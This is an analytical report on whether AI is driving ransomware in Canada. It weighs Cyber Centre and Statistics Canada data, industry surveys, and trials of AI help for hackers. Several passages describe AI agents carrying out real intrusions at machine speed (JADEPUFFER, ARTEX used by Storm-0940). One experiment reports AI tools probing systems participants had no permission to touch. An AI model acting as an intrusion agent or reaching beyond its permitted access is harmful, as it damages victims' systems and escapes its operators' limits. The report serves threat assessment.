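Unit 42 first called its case a ransomware attack. A day later, as Cornelißen noticed, it added a correction saying the attack was an intrusion and changed "ransomware attack" to "ransom attack" in the text. But a ransom demand over stolen data could still count as ransomware under the Cyber Centre's broader definition.

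By November, the same team had tracked more campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate intrusions with standard hacking tools (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September, against targets that included governments, schools and manufacturers. In each one, the attackers got in through a vulnerable web application by conventional means, then had an agent take over.

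In one of these campaigns, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or roughly one every ten seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. The agents left headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts, much as JADEPUFFER's did, which helped the researchers recognize them.

### ARTEX and Storm-0940

JADEPUFFER had one known victim. The largest known campaign with agents, by a group that works for a state, had hundreds of targets.

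The group used ARTEX, a tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. ARTEX coordinates a team of agents and works with any AI model the user chooses. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that someone using the name "Autumn-27" released it earlier in 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The developer wrote that it was for learning and research, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

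Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes a campaign that used ARTEX to Storm-0940, the company's name for a Chinese group that has been active since 2021 and mostly steals data. Since September, the group had targeted governments, banks, manufacturers, energy companies and others. Most of the attempts failed, but the group gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of many organizations. In several cases, it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization.

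Storm-0940 also attacked ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. The attackers stole credentials for a ConnectWise service that backs up customers' Microsoft and Google accounts. Customers had given this service wide access to their data, so the attackers could use that access without breaking into each customer separately. Microsoft says ARTEX sped up this part of the attack.

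The most quoted number from the incident is 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, but an ordinary script can try passwords at that rate. According to Greig, nearly 98% of the activity also ended in a message that the account was locked, and more than 111,000 attempts failed on 11 October alone. The three-hour break-ins are better evidence of what agents add, because they required several different steps in succession.

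### From spies to criminals

Storm-0940's campaign was espionage. Microsoft reports no encryption or ransom demands, so the campaign does not count as a ransomware attack. It is relevant to the Cyber Centre's warning because a ransomware group has to do most of the same work before it can encrypt anything: find a target, get in, collect logins and gain higher privileges. Ransomware affiliates can therefore use the same tools as spies for this work.

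Criminals had started using ARTEX by then. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that began using it against financial organizations in October. "Financially motivated" covers fraud and theft as well as ransomware, so this is not yet a case of ransomware with ARTEX, but it does show that criminals were using the tool within months of its release.

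Three weeks later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. Microsoft says they used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as surveying networks and attacking passwords. These groups already knew how to break into networks, so their use of ARTEX is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill.

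The developer stopped sharing the code on 8 October. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says people had copied it more than 12,000 times by then. Withdrawing the original does not remove those copies, though many presumably belong to students and security professionals.

### What the Cyber Centre has found

In its October 2026 bulletin on agents, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security treats the identity of Storm-0940 as less important than the tool, a "reusable framework" that other attackers can use. It adds that none of the techniques are new, but one system can now connect them and repeat them against many targets.

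The Centre also writes that cyberattacks are "not yet fully autonomous". People still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the work in between. This is a fair description of JADEPUFFER too, and it is more careful than the passage in the Centre's ransomware playbook about an agent that does everything in one continuous run. The Centre's November advisory on AI hacking tools repeats that passage and cites the playbook.

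For now, according to the bulletin, much of this activity is noisy enough for skilled defenders to detect. The locked accounts in the ConnectWise case are an example. The Centre judges that such attacks will "likely" become more targeted and harder to detect, but this forecast could easily be wrong.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's November advisory reports on servers around the world that run hacking tools with built-in AI. About 46% of the servers were associated with ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI, and several other tools made up the rest. These are shares of the servers the Centre could identify, not of attacks. The Centre does not give the total number of servers, and some may belong to people testing their own systems.

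The advisory also reports that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organizations in several sectors for several months, and were still doing so when the Centre published it. The Centre has not attributed the activity to anyone, so spies, criminals or both could be behind it. In late September, the Centre had also issued a statement about suspicious activity against public websites, including the federal government's. It suspected that AI agents were responsible for some of that activity.

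The Centre notes that a targeted organization has not necessarily been breached. It doesn't report whether any of the attempts from ARTEX servers succeeded, and it doesn't connect them to ransomware. The advisory is good evidence that agents are already trying to get into Canadian networks, but not that a Canadian organization has paid a ransom because of one.

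## Whether ransomware is increasing in Canada

The Outlook's claim that ransomware is increasing does not depend on AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judges that attacks on Canadian organizations are increasing every year, including in most sectors, and its chart shows an average increase of 26% a year. But the figures in Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) and the previous edition imply that the share of businesses hit by ransomware hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. Both findings can be right because the agencies counted different things.

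### What could be increasing

The Cyber Centre counts the ransomware incidents it knows about, so it misses any attack that the victim didn't disclose and the Centre didn't detect. Statistics Canada surveys a sample of businesses, so it can pick up attacks that nobody reported. Its survey leaves out public administration and businesses with fewer than ten employees.

Anyone can count the victims named on leak sites, where ransomware groups publish data from those who refuse to pay. These counts miss victims who paid quickly and include false claims, such as FunkSec's recycled leaks. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, some groups also try to post as many victims as possible, whatever their size, to build a reputation. The number of posts can therefore grow faster than the damage from ransomware.

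Payments are harder to track. Companies may not want to admit in surveys that they paid. The federal financial intelligence agency sees some of the money when criminals launder it, but the statement that the Outlook cites combines ransomware with fraud. The Centre writes that payments have fluctuated over the past four years, and suggests that victims may be making fewer or smaller payments while the number of victims grows. This is possible. If twice as many organizations are attacked but the share that pays falls by half, the number of payments stays the same.

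Recovery costs are what victims spend on getting back to normal. Statistics Canada collects them too, but for all cyber incidents together.

### The 26% figure

The Outlook's chart covers ransomware incidents known to the Cyber Centre from 2021 to 2024, with an estimate for 2025. The number fell slightly in 2022, so incidents have not increased every year.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does not give the number of incidents for any year, in either the web edition or the PDF. The chart's vertical axis is labelled "Volume of incidents" but has no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the count went from 50 to 90 or from 500 to 900. If the counts are small, one busy group can change the percentage a lot. The *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* attributes more than 25 incidents in Canada to one ransomware-as-a-service group.

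An average of yearly changes also differs from total growth. The table shows three ways 100 incidents in 2021 could have grown by an average of 26% a year.

| Yearly changes | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +26%, +26%, +26% | 100 | 126 | 159 | 200 | 100% |
| -10%, +60%, +28% | 100 | 90 | 144 | 184 | 84% |
| -5%, +80%, +3% | 100 | 95 | 171 | 176 | 76% |

Because the count dipped in 2022, its total increase over the three years depends on how the Centre calculated the 26% average. If the figure is a simple average of the yearly changes, the count rose by less than 93%. It rose by at least 69% if the 2022 fall was no more than 10% and the count never fell again. If the Centre instead calculated the constant yearly rate that leads from the first count to the last, the count doubled. The Centre doesn't explain its method, though "average year-over-year increase"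 sounds more like a simple average.

Even 69% would be a large increase. The average also does not show when the growth happened, which is the more serious problem. In the last row of the table, growth had almost stopped by 2024. The Centre states that it saw more incidents in 2024 than in 2023 but does not say how many more.

This matters for the 2025 estimate, which assumes that the average increase continues. The Centre's cut-off was in early September, so it had at most about eight months of data for 2025. If it just added another 26%, the estimate is not evidence that ransomware increased that year.

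The Centre could have made the increase look larger by starting from 2022, the lowest year. The count in the middle row of the table more than doubles in the two years after that.

### What businesses told Statistics Canada

Statistics Canada has run its *Canadian Survey of Cyber Security and Cybercrime* every two years since 2017. Answering is compulsory, according to the questionnaire, so companies that find the subject embarrassing can't opt out. For 2023, the agency sampled 12,462 businesses, and about 8,800 of them (71%) responded. The "over 12,000" in the Outlook is the sample size, not the number of responses.

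The Outlook reports that 13% of businesses with cyber incidents in 2023 identified ransomware as the method, "a 2% increase" since 2021. The share rose by two percentage points, from 11%, which is a relative increase of 18%. The Outlook doesn't mention that the share of businesses affected by any cyber incident fell from 21% in 2019 to 16% in 2023. Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2021* (2022) reports 18% for 2021.

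Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all businesses hit by ransomware.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses affected by any cyber incident | 18% | 16% |
| Share of those businesses hit by ransomware | 11% | 13% |
| Share of all businesses hit by ransomware | 1.98% | 2.08% |

The increase is a tenth of a percentage point and may only reflect rounding. The chart data in Statistics Canada's *Methods most commonly used for cyber security incidents, Canada, 2021 and 2023* give the ransomware shares only as whole numbers. The calculated share could therefore be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.1% for 2021 and from 1.9% to 2.2% for 2023, so it might have fallen slightly.

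Sampling adds more uncertainty. With a simple random sample of 8,800 businesses, an estimate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Statistics Canada's sample is more complicated, but a change of 0.1 points is too small to mean much.

The longer trend is also unclear. In Statistics Canada's *Types of cyber security incidents that impacted businesses, Canada*, the share of businesses that faced an attempt to steal money or demand a ransom fell from 8.8% in 2019 to 6.7% in 2021. That category includes theft without a ransom demand, so ransomware could have increased even as the total fell.

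CTV News' *Huge ransoms paid out by some Canadian businesses* also puts the share of businesses hit by ransomware in 2023 at about 2%, based on a sample representing 208,537 businesses. That works out to roughly 4,300 businesses that year.

The Cyber Centre probably hears about only a small share of ransomware attacks in Canada. In the year to March 2025, it responded to 2,561 cyber incidents of every kind, 1,155 of them at federal institutions, according to Communications Security Establishment Canada (2025). The number of incidents it knows about could therefore have risen a lot while the total number of attacks on businesses stayed about the same.

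The growth in the Centre's count may still reflect a real increase in ransomware. The survey does not cover public administration, where ransomware may have increased more. It also ends in 2023, and much of the growth in the count may have come in 2024.

The two agencies' accounts of cyber incidents in general differ in the same way. In October 2024, Statistics Canada reported that the share of businesses affected was still declining. That month, the foreword to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's national threat assessment described "a sharp increase in both the number and severity of cyber incidents" over two years, many of them aimed at essential services. Hospitals and power companies may well have fared worse over that period than the average business with 30 employees.

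### Under-reporting and better detection

The Cyber Centre judges that the true number of ransomware incidents is "almost certainly" higher than its chart shows, because many victims don't report them. This is surely right, but underreporting doesn't by itself distort the trend. If the Centre always learned of one attack in ten, its count would be far too low, but its growth rate would still be correct. The growth rate would be wrong only if the share of attacks the Centre learns of changed.

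The share of affected businesses that report cyber incidents to the police does change. According to Statistics Canada, it rose from 10% in 2021 to 13% in 2023. Out of every 1,000 businesses, about 180 were affected in 2021 and 18 went to the police. In 2023, about 160 were affected and 21 went to the police. The police would have heard from about 16% more businesses, although 11% fewer were affected.

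The same caution applies to the official crime statistics. Statistics Canada's *Police-reported hate crime and cybercrime, preliminary quarterly data, fourth quarter 2025* (2026) is more recent than the survey, but it covers only crime that the police know about.

Reported incidents also tend to be more serious. Statistics Canada found that in 2021, businesses that went to the police had spent an average of $53,500 on recovery, compared with $14,000 for those that didn't. In 2023, the most common reason for not reporting an incident was that the business had resolved it internally.

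Better detection is another possible reason for the Cyber Centre's rising count. In the year to March 2026, the Centre responded to 3,216 cyber incidents of all kinds at federal institutions and critical infrastructure, 26% more than the year before. (The percentage matches the ransomware figure by coincidence.) Communications Security Establishment Canada reports that the Centre found 2,282 of these incidents itself and that the affected organizations reported the other 934. So about 71% of the count depends on what the Centre can detect.

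The Centre can detect more malicious activity every year because it has been installing sensors on the systems of provincial and territorial governments. In 2025 these sensors produced about 150 reports. An intrusion that nobody would have noticed in 2021 may now appear in the statistics.

The Centre's numbers can also fall because its sources change. Its warnings to organizations about to be hit by ransomware fell from 336 to 67 in a year, and the Centre links such changes to its intelligence partnerships rather than to a lack of criminals.

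Better detection probably matters less for ransomware than for spying, because ransomware criminals eventually announce themselves to the victim. The Centre does not publish how many of the incidents in its ransomware chart it found through its own monitoring, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

Detection could also have affected the Statistics Canada survey, but in the opposite direction. The share of businesses with cyber security employees fell from 61% in 2021 to 50% in 2023, partly because more of them used outside consultants. Businesses with such employees are more likely to notice an incident, so some of the decline in reported incidents may be due to businesses noticing fewer of them, although a business would still notice that its files were locked.

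### Newer surveys, with much higher numbers

Statistics Canada does not seem to have published results for 2025 yet. Two other Canadian surveys are more recent, but their results are so different that they can't be added to the same series.

In August 2025, the Canadian Internet Registration Authority (CIRA), which manages the .ca domain, surveyed 500 people online who make decisions about cyber security. It found that 24% of their organizations had been victims of ransomware in the previous 12 months (CIRA, 2025). The telephone company TELUS, which also sells security services, had the research firm IDC survey more than 500 people who make or influence IT decisions. TELUS's *Beyond the ransom* (2026) reports that 85% of organizations had experienced at least one ransomware incident in 12 months.

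| Survey | Hit by ransomware in a year | Share of victims that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Canada, 2023 | About 2% | 12% |
| CIRA, 2025 | 24% | 74% |
| TELUS, 2026 | 85% | 48% |

Growth in ransomware can't explain these differences. Ransomware would have had to increase twelvefold for the share to go from 2% to 24% in two years, and nothing in the Cyber Centre's figures suggests that. If the 85% figure applied to all the businesses that Statistics Canada's sample represents, ransomware would hit about 177,000 of them a year, or nearly 500 a day.

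The surveys probably reached different kinds of organizations. Companies with someone in charge of cyber security tend to be larger than average, and large businesses are more likely to be attacked. Even so, Statistics Canada found that only 30% of large businesses were affected by a cyber incident of any kind in 2023.

The surveys also ask different questions. Statistics Canada asks only about incidents that affected the business. TELUS does not define a "ransomware incident" in its summary, and some respondents may have counted an infected email that their filter stopped. People who have experienced a cyber attack may also be more willing to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about the subject.

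Statistics Canada's estimate of the share of organizations hit by ransomware is the most trustworthy of the three, because it has by far the largest sample and companies have to answer. Its payment figures are more doubtful. In the 2021 survey, 82% of ransomware victims said they hadn't paid, and Tech Newsday's *Most Canadian firms hit by ransomware tell StatsCan they didn’t pay up* reported that experts were sceptical. The agency replied that it keeps all answers confidential and uses them only for research and statistics, but a manager who has told customers that the company never pays criminals may still be unwilling to report a payment.

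In the TELUS study, the share of respondents who were uncomfortable saying whether they had paid a ransom fell from 35% in 2021 to 5% in 2026. Among those who answered, the share that had paid rose slightly to 48%, which TELUS describes as a 4% increase. That increase could come entirely from people who would not have answered in 2021.

Comparing results from the same survey over time is safer than comparing different surveys. TELUS reports that the 85% is "an 18% increase over the last four years". The earlier figure was 67% if TELUS means percentage points, or about 72% if it means a relative increase. Either figure is evidence that ransomware has become more common among the kind of organizations TELUS surveys, as long as it chose them the same way both times.

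CIRA's results show less change. *Canadian firms say cybersecurity budgets falling short as attacks grow* (Deschamps, 2026) reports that four in ten organizations had experienced a cyber attack in the past year, compared with 43% in the 2025 survey. Among ransomware victims, 75% paid, almost the same share as before. Neither figure shows the growth in attacks that the headline describes.

Leak sites can provide more recent numbers than any survey because criminals update them constantly. Sandle (2026), in *Ransomware's invisible majority*, reports a 77% increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims. That figure is not specific to Canada, and it counts criminals' claims rather than confirmed attacks. A useful Canadian count would have to remove duplicates and false claims, and treat a company's foreign branches the same way every year.

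### What the $1.2 billion covers

The Outlook's section on ransomware in Canada also reports that Canadian businesses spent 1.2 billion dollars on recovering from cyber incidents in 2023, twice as much as in 2021. The Outlook describes the figure correctly, but a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of ransomware alone.

The total cost covers every kind of cyber incident in the survey. Half of the affected businesses had experienced scams and fraud, 31% identity theft, and 13% ransomware. Statistics Canada's summary does not break down the cost by method. Taking 13% of the total would give about 160 million dollars for ransomware, but that is probably too low, because rebuilding a company's systems costs more than dealing with a typical scam. The true figure could be several times higher, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

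Costs rose even though fewer businesses were affected. If the number of businesses in Canada stayed about the same, the average cost per affected business more than doubled, to roughly 36,000 dollars. Statistics Canada suggests that incidents may be becoming more financially damaging. A few very expensive attacks could also have raised the total, since large businesses accounted for about 500 million dollars of it.

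Costs tripled between 2019 and 2023, from about 400 million dollars. CTV News calls the rise sixfold because, like Global News, it mistakes the 200 million dollar increase between 2019 and 2021 for an earlier total.

More recently, IBM put the average cost of a data breach to Canadian businesses at a record of more than 7 million dollars, according to Global News' *Data breach costs mount as attacks target critical infrastructure*. This figure is also not specific to ransomware. It is about 200 times Statistics Canada's average per incident, so IBM must be looking at much more serious ones.

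Ransom payments are a poor measure of these costs. In the TELUS study, the ransom averaged only 18% of the direct cost of an incident. An organization that refuses to pay can still lose a lot of money, and its loss won't appear in any count of payments.

### AI's share of the increase

None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. The Cyber Centre's chart has one total per year. Statistics Canada's list of attack methods includes password cracking and identity theft, but not AI. TELUS writes that criminals are using "AI-enabled" ransomware-as-a-service to attack on a large scale, but gives no figure.

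Next to its chart, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security credits RaaS with lowering the barriers to entry and does not mention AI.

AI may have contributed to the increase. The Centre's count dipped in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by 2024 the count was well above its 2021 level. But Akira appeared and Play opened to affiliates in 2023, which could also explain some of the rise. The Centre also notes that police action and geopolitical events make cybercrime rise and fall, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. To measure AI's contribution, the Centre would need to know whether the attackers used it in each incident, and investigators often can't tell.

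## Whether AI leads to more ransomware attacks

Since no count of attacks separates out AI's share, the case that AI increases ransomware rests mostly on an argument. The Cyber Centre supplies one piece of it in the Outlook, that AI helps reduce the limits of skill and resources that criminals face. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A lack of skill and resources limits how many people carry out ransomware attacks, and how often.
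2. AI relaxes that limit.
3. So more people attack, or the same people attack more often.
4. So the harm from ransomware grows.

Each step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, AI could make attacks easier without increasing their number if a shortage of something else limited how many attacks criminals could carry out.

### What keeps people out of ransomware

Criminals could already rent ransomware and buy access to victims' networks from brokers, so those with money did not need a chatbot to write encryption software.

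Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of criminal forums by researchers at three British universities, go further and argue that technical skill now matters only marginally in cybercrime, because most criminals reuse other people's scripts and tools. In their account, a criminal business has more trouble with the dull work of administration, customer service and cashing out, while the police and technology companies try to disrupt it. The study covers small-time criminals, not organized ransomware groups, which need more skill to move around inside a company's network. But cashing out must be at least as hard with a million-dollar ransom as with the proceeds of a small scam.

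Ransomware criminals also need partners they can trust. A group called VanHelsing collapsed after one of its developers ran off with the money and the decryption keys, according to DLA Piper's summary of S-RM's cases. AI can make an accomplice unnecessary. The person who used Claude Code against 17 organizations had it do work that would otherwise have taken a team.

Stolen logins, however, don't seem scarce. SiliconANGLE, citing the security company Flashpoint, reports that malware that steals logins infected 7.4 million computers in the first half of 2026 and collected 1.7 billion credentials and similar records. Most of these are probably useless for attacking a company. But if one in 100,000 opened a way into a company's network, that would be 17,000 ways in, almost three times the 6,256 ransomware victims verified worldwide in the same six months. Testing the logins and following up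 the good ones takes labour, which AI agents can supply. The argument's first step is therefore more convincing about labour than about skill.

### Help for beginners

The most direct test of whether AI helps beginners is a randomized trial that RAND, a research organization, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges arranged in three chains, each imitating a complete attack. Half of the participants could use leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

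On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points higher for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. But the trial split its 157 participants by skill and access to AI, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and an 18-point increase would matter a lot if it were real.

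AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. This kind of help would lower a barrier to entry, since many would-be criminals presumably give up early. However, the models' safeguards hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

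The trial was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running newer models, solved each of the same challenges in less than an hour, including those that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial. The whole set cost less than 20 US dollars. The researchers gave Claude Code instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a program got stuck.

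No novices took part in this second study. The researchers showed that an agent needs little expert guidance, and inferred that a beginner who could install Claude Code would manage too. A real beginner would also have to choose a victim, get around the model's safeguards and avoid being noticed by defenders, who were absent from the challenges. Breaking in is also only part of a ransomware attack. Still, the results largely refute the view that the AI agents of 2026 can't help unskilled people with the technical work, though that view was reasonable for the chatbots of 2025.

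### Speed for people with experience

AI could also increase the number of attacks if experienced attackers use the time it saves them to attack more victims, even if no new criminals take up ransomware.

A Chinese experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs by their penetration testing experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other had to work without AI. Each had eight hours to find weaknesses in a test network whose inner part had no direct connection to the outside.

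The people with AI found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, against 5.6 for those without. More importantly for ransomware, 13 of the 20 people with AI got into the inner network, compared with 3 of the 20 without. An agent running the same model on its own found 22 weaknesses but never got inside, so the human partner still contributed something. A person working without AI got the highest score.

AI users were also much more likely to test systems they had no permission to touch (15 did, compared with 2 in the other group). Criminals have no permission anyway, but an AI agent that accesses systems unnecessarily may set off alarms or break something by accident.

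IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports broadly similar results from a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams presumably chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized trial. The contest also took place before RAND's second study, which found that agents needed much less help.

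Agents can be cheaper as well as faster. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 computers. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost 18 US dollars an hour, compared with 60 for a professional. The agents raised more false alarms and had trouble with graphical interfaces, so an agent doesn't always achieve as much in an hour as a person does. But an attacker can run many agents at once, and they won't steal the proceeds as a human accomplice might.

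### What criminals tell each other, and what they ask Claude

Experiments show what people can do with AI, but not how criminals use it. To study criminal use, Hughes and colleagues searched nearly 98,000 forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later extended the data to July 2026.

The researchers found that AI mostly helped people who could already program, who used it instead of searching the web for error messages and copying code from other sites. Beginners got little out of it and were better off with ready-made scripts. One forum user explained how to disguise malware with an AI model's help, and another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could go home after an hour. The researchers saw almost no discussion of using AI to expand ransomware operations.

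The later data show that forum members began using Claude for programming in large numbers from January 2026, but this change doesn't support the argument. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get useful results, and other members announced finished software projects but then complained that they couldn't make money from them. This fits the researchers' view that code was never the main thing holding these people back.

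Evidence from forums may miss serious ransomware criminals, who have reason not to explain their methods there. Flashpoint claims that criminals have moved much of their AI work to private systems, where outsiders can't see it. This is plausible, though Flashpoint sells intelligence about criminals and so benefits from the idea that they are hard to observe. Hughes and colleagues concede that successful users may have no reason to post, but reply that the forums reward people who can show off a working method, and that members do share their successes with AI in areas such as fake social media accounts and spam websites. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has transformed small-time hacking, but a much weaker one to doubt that it helps a group like Akira.

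Anthropic can see some misuse of its models that doesn't appear on the forums. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account based on the user, how much the model contributed and the possible harm. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

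Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About two-thirds asked for help with malware, and only 6.5% used Claude to move between systems inside a victim's network. But in the second half of the period, more users with low or moderate skill used it in live operations. This increase is the best evidence from real criminals against the forum study's conclusion that AI does little for the unskilled.

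Guru and colleagues partly acknowledge the limits of their analysis. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 may not be typical even of the users that Anthropic banned. They also write that more people are using AI for cyber operations, but their evidence is the share with higher scores, which could rise even if the number of users fell.

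### The same old ways in

Kevin Beaumont, a critic of the withdrawn MIT paper, wrote in November 2025 that incident responders still see "the classics": stolen logins and attacks on unpatched devices at the edge of a network. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

The classics are the same in data published since then, but their order has changed. In its annual report on data breaches, Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen logins for the first time in 19 years. However, the report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Beaumont was talking about the same period, so the report can't show what has happened since.

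*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware by the British security company Sophos, found the opposite trend. It reports that the share of attacks that started with a software flaw fell from 32% to 18%, behind malicious emails, phishing and stolen logins. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement, because Verizon looks at breaches of every kind and Sophos asks ransomware victims what they think happened. Sophos traced 67% of the cases its own staff handled to identity problems, which mostly means that attackers got hold of someone's login. DLA Piper reports that remote access protected by only a password was the main way in among S-RM's cases.

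Verizon's press release describes the rise in attacks through software flaws as happening "in an AI world", while Sophos suggests that the fall it found shows AI helping defenders find and fix flaws. If AI can explain both results, neither is much evidence about its effect.

Beaumont was right about the entry routes, but investigators can't tell from an entry route whether an attacker used AI. They may find that an intruder used a stolen password without learning whether a person or an AI picked it out of millions. JADEPUFFER's agent came in through a well-known flaw and then used default passwords, so its attack would look like any other in a table of entry routes.

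AI can also let more people use an old method of attack, exploiting known software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE, attack code was public for 4,015 of the 21,667 software flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. An unskilled attacker who wanted to exploit one of the others had to wait for somebody to write the code. Sperisen and colleagues argue that an AI agent can now write and run it on request.

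The percentage of ransomware attacks that come through each route can't show whether AI has increased the total number. If AI doubled the attacks through every route, each route's share would stay the same. To detect such a change, investigators would need to count attacks and measure how quickly they follow the disclosure of a security flaw.

The claim that ransomware with generative AI is "not a thing" was already too strong in November 2025, because Anthropic had described someone selling ransomware written with Claude three months earlier. JADEPUFFER has since shown the claim to be wrong. But one agent-run attack and a few sellers don't refute Beaumont's main point, which was that AI isn't behind much of the world's ransomware.

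### More attackers, or busier ones

Ransomware attacks had 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than in the first half of 2025. If AI were mainly bringing in newcomers, the number of attackers should be rising quickly too.

The number of ransomware groups is rising, but the figures are counts of names, not people. S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58. ISACA reports 1,100 emerging threat actors that year, an increase of 22.9%, though this includes hacktivists and people who sell stolen data. A group that changes its name, as Hunters International very likely did, can look new even though nobody has joined, and a group that breaks up after police action may turn into three.

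Established groups also still carry out many of the attacks. Akira and Qilin together accounted for almost half of S-RM's ransomware cases, which suggests that any increase comes more from experienced criminals than from beginners. These groups could be busier because of AI, because they have recruited more affiliates or because other groups have closed.

People who gain new abilities from AI may not choose ransomware. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals used AI most successfully in romance scams, fake accounts and websites built to attract advertising money. These bring in less per victim, but they don't require breaking into a company, negotiating for weeks or laundering a large ransom. For the third step, there is therefore reasonable evidence that existing criminals attack more often, but little evidence that newcomers take up ransomware.

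### What victims lose

The Sophos survey is useful for the last step because Sophos has asked about losses every year. It covers organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries, not including Canada. The results in the table come only from victims, so they can't show whether attacks became more common. Amounts are in US dollars.

| | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
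| Attacks that encrypted data | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| Victims with encrypted data that used backups | 68% | 54% | 66% |
| Victims with encrypted data that paid | 56% | 49% | 48% |
| Median ransom payment | About $2 million | $1 million | $769,000 |
| Average recovery cost, without the ransom | $2.73 million | $1.53 million | $1.70 million |

Recovery costs and encryption both rose in the latest year but remain well below their 2024 levels. If AI has made ransomware more destructive since 2024, something else has more than offset that effect.

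The increase in recovery costs is also less general than it looks. The average rose by 11%, but the median stayed at $375,000, so the bill in the middle of the range didn't change and the most expensive cases pulled the average up. (Sophos calls $1.7 million the "typical" bill in its introduction, which is misleading when half the victims spent $375,000 or less.)

Ransom payments got smaller, but the share of victims who paid did not fall. The 48% payment rate covers only victims whose data the attackers encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. About 27% of all victims therefore paid to get data back, compared with about 25% the year before. S-RM's figure for 2025 was similar, at 24%, and the average ransom in its cases was $296,000.

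Total payments can fall even when attacks increase. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 organizations in one year, and 30% of them pay an average of $500,000. The criminals collect $150 million. The next year they attack 1,450 organizations, but only 20% pay, and the average payment is $400,000. They collect $116 million, about 23% less than the year before, even though they attacked 45% more organizations.

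Payments might fall because backups have improved, or because criminals may be attacking smaller organizations. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was about $140,000 for organizations with less than $50 million in revenue, and $5.7 million for those with more than $5 billion. If AI made small companies worth attacking, the median payment would drop even if large companies paid as much as before. Falling payments are therefore compatible with AI making the problem worse, though they are not evidence for it.

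Incompetent attackers could also do a lot of damage while earning very little. Locking files is much easier than being able to unlock them again, which requires the attacker to store the right key safely and supply a tool that works on every file. JADEPUFFER's operator lost the key. BlackCard, another group in S-RM's cases, accidentally wiped servers while stealing data. When attackers can't restore the files, victims have nothing to gain by paying for them, so the harm appears in recovery costs rather than ransom payments.

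So far this seems to be rare. Only 2% of the organizations with encrypted data told Sophos that they got none of it back. The interviews took place between January and March 2026, before JADEPUFFER, and a company that had closed after losing everything would not have answered. But the figure should have been higher if beginners with AI had been wrecking many networks in 2025.

### Separating AI from other causes

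A rise in attacks after the release of a new AI model is weak evidence that AI caused it, because ransomware-as-a-service, police operations and the price of bitcoin changed over the same years. Comparisons that account for these changes could provide stronger evidence.

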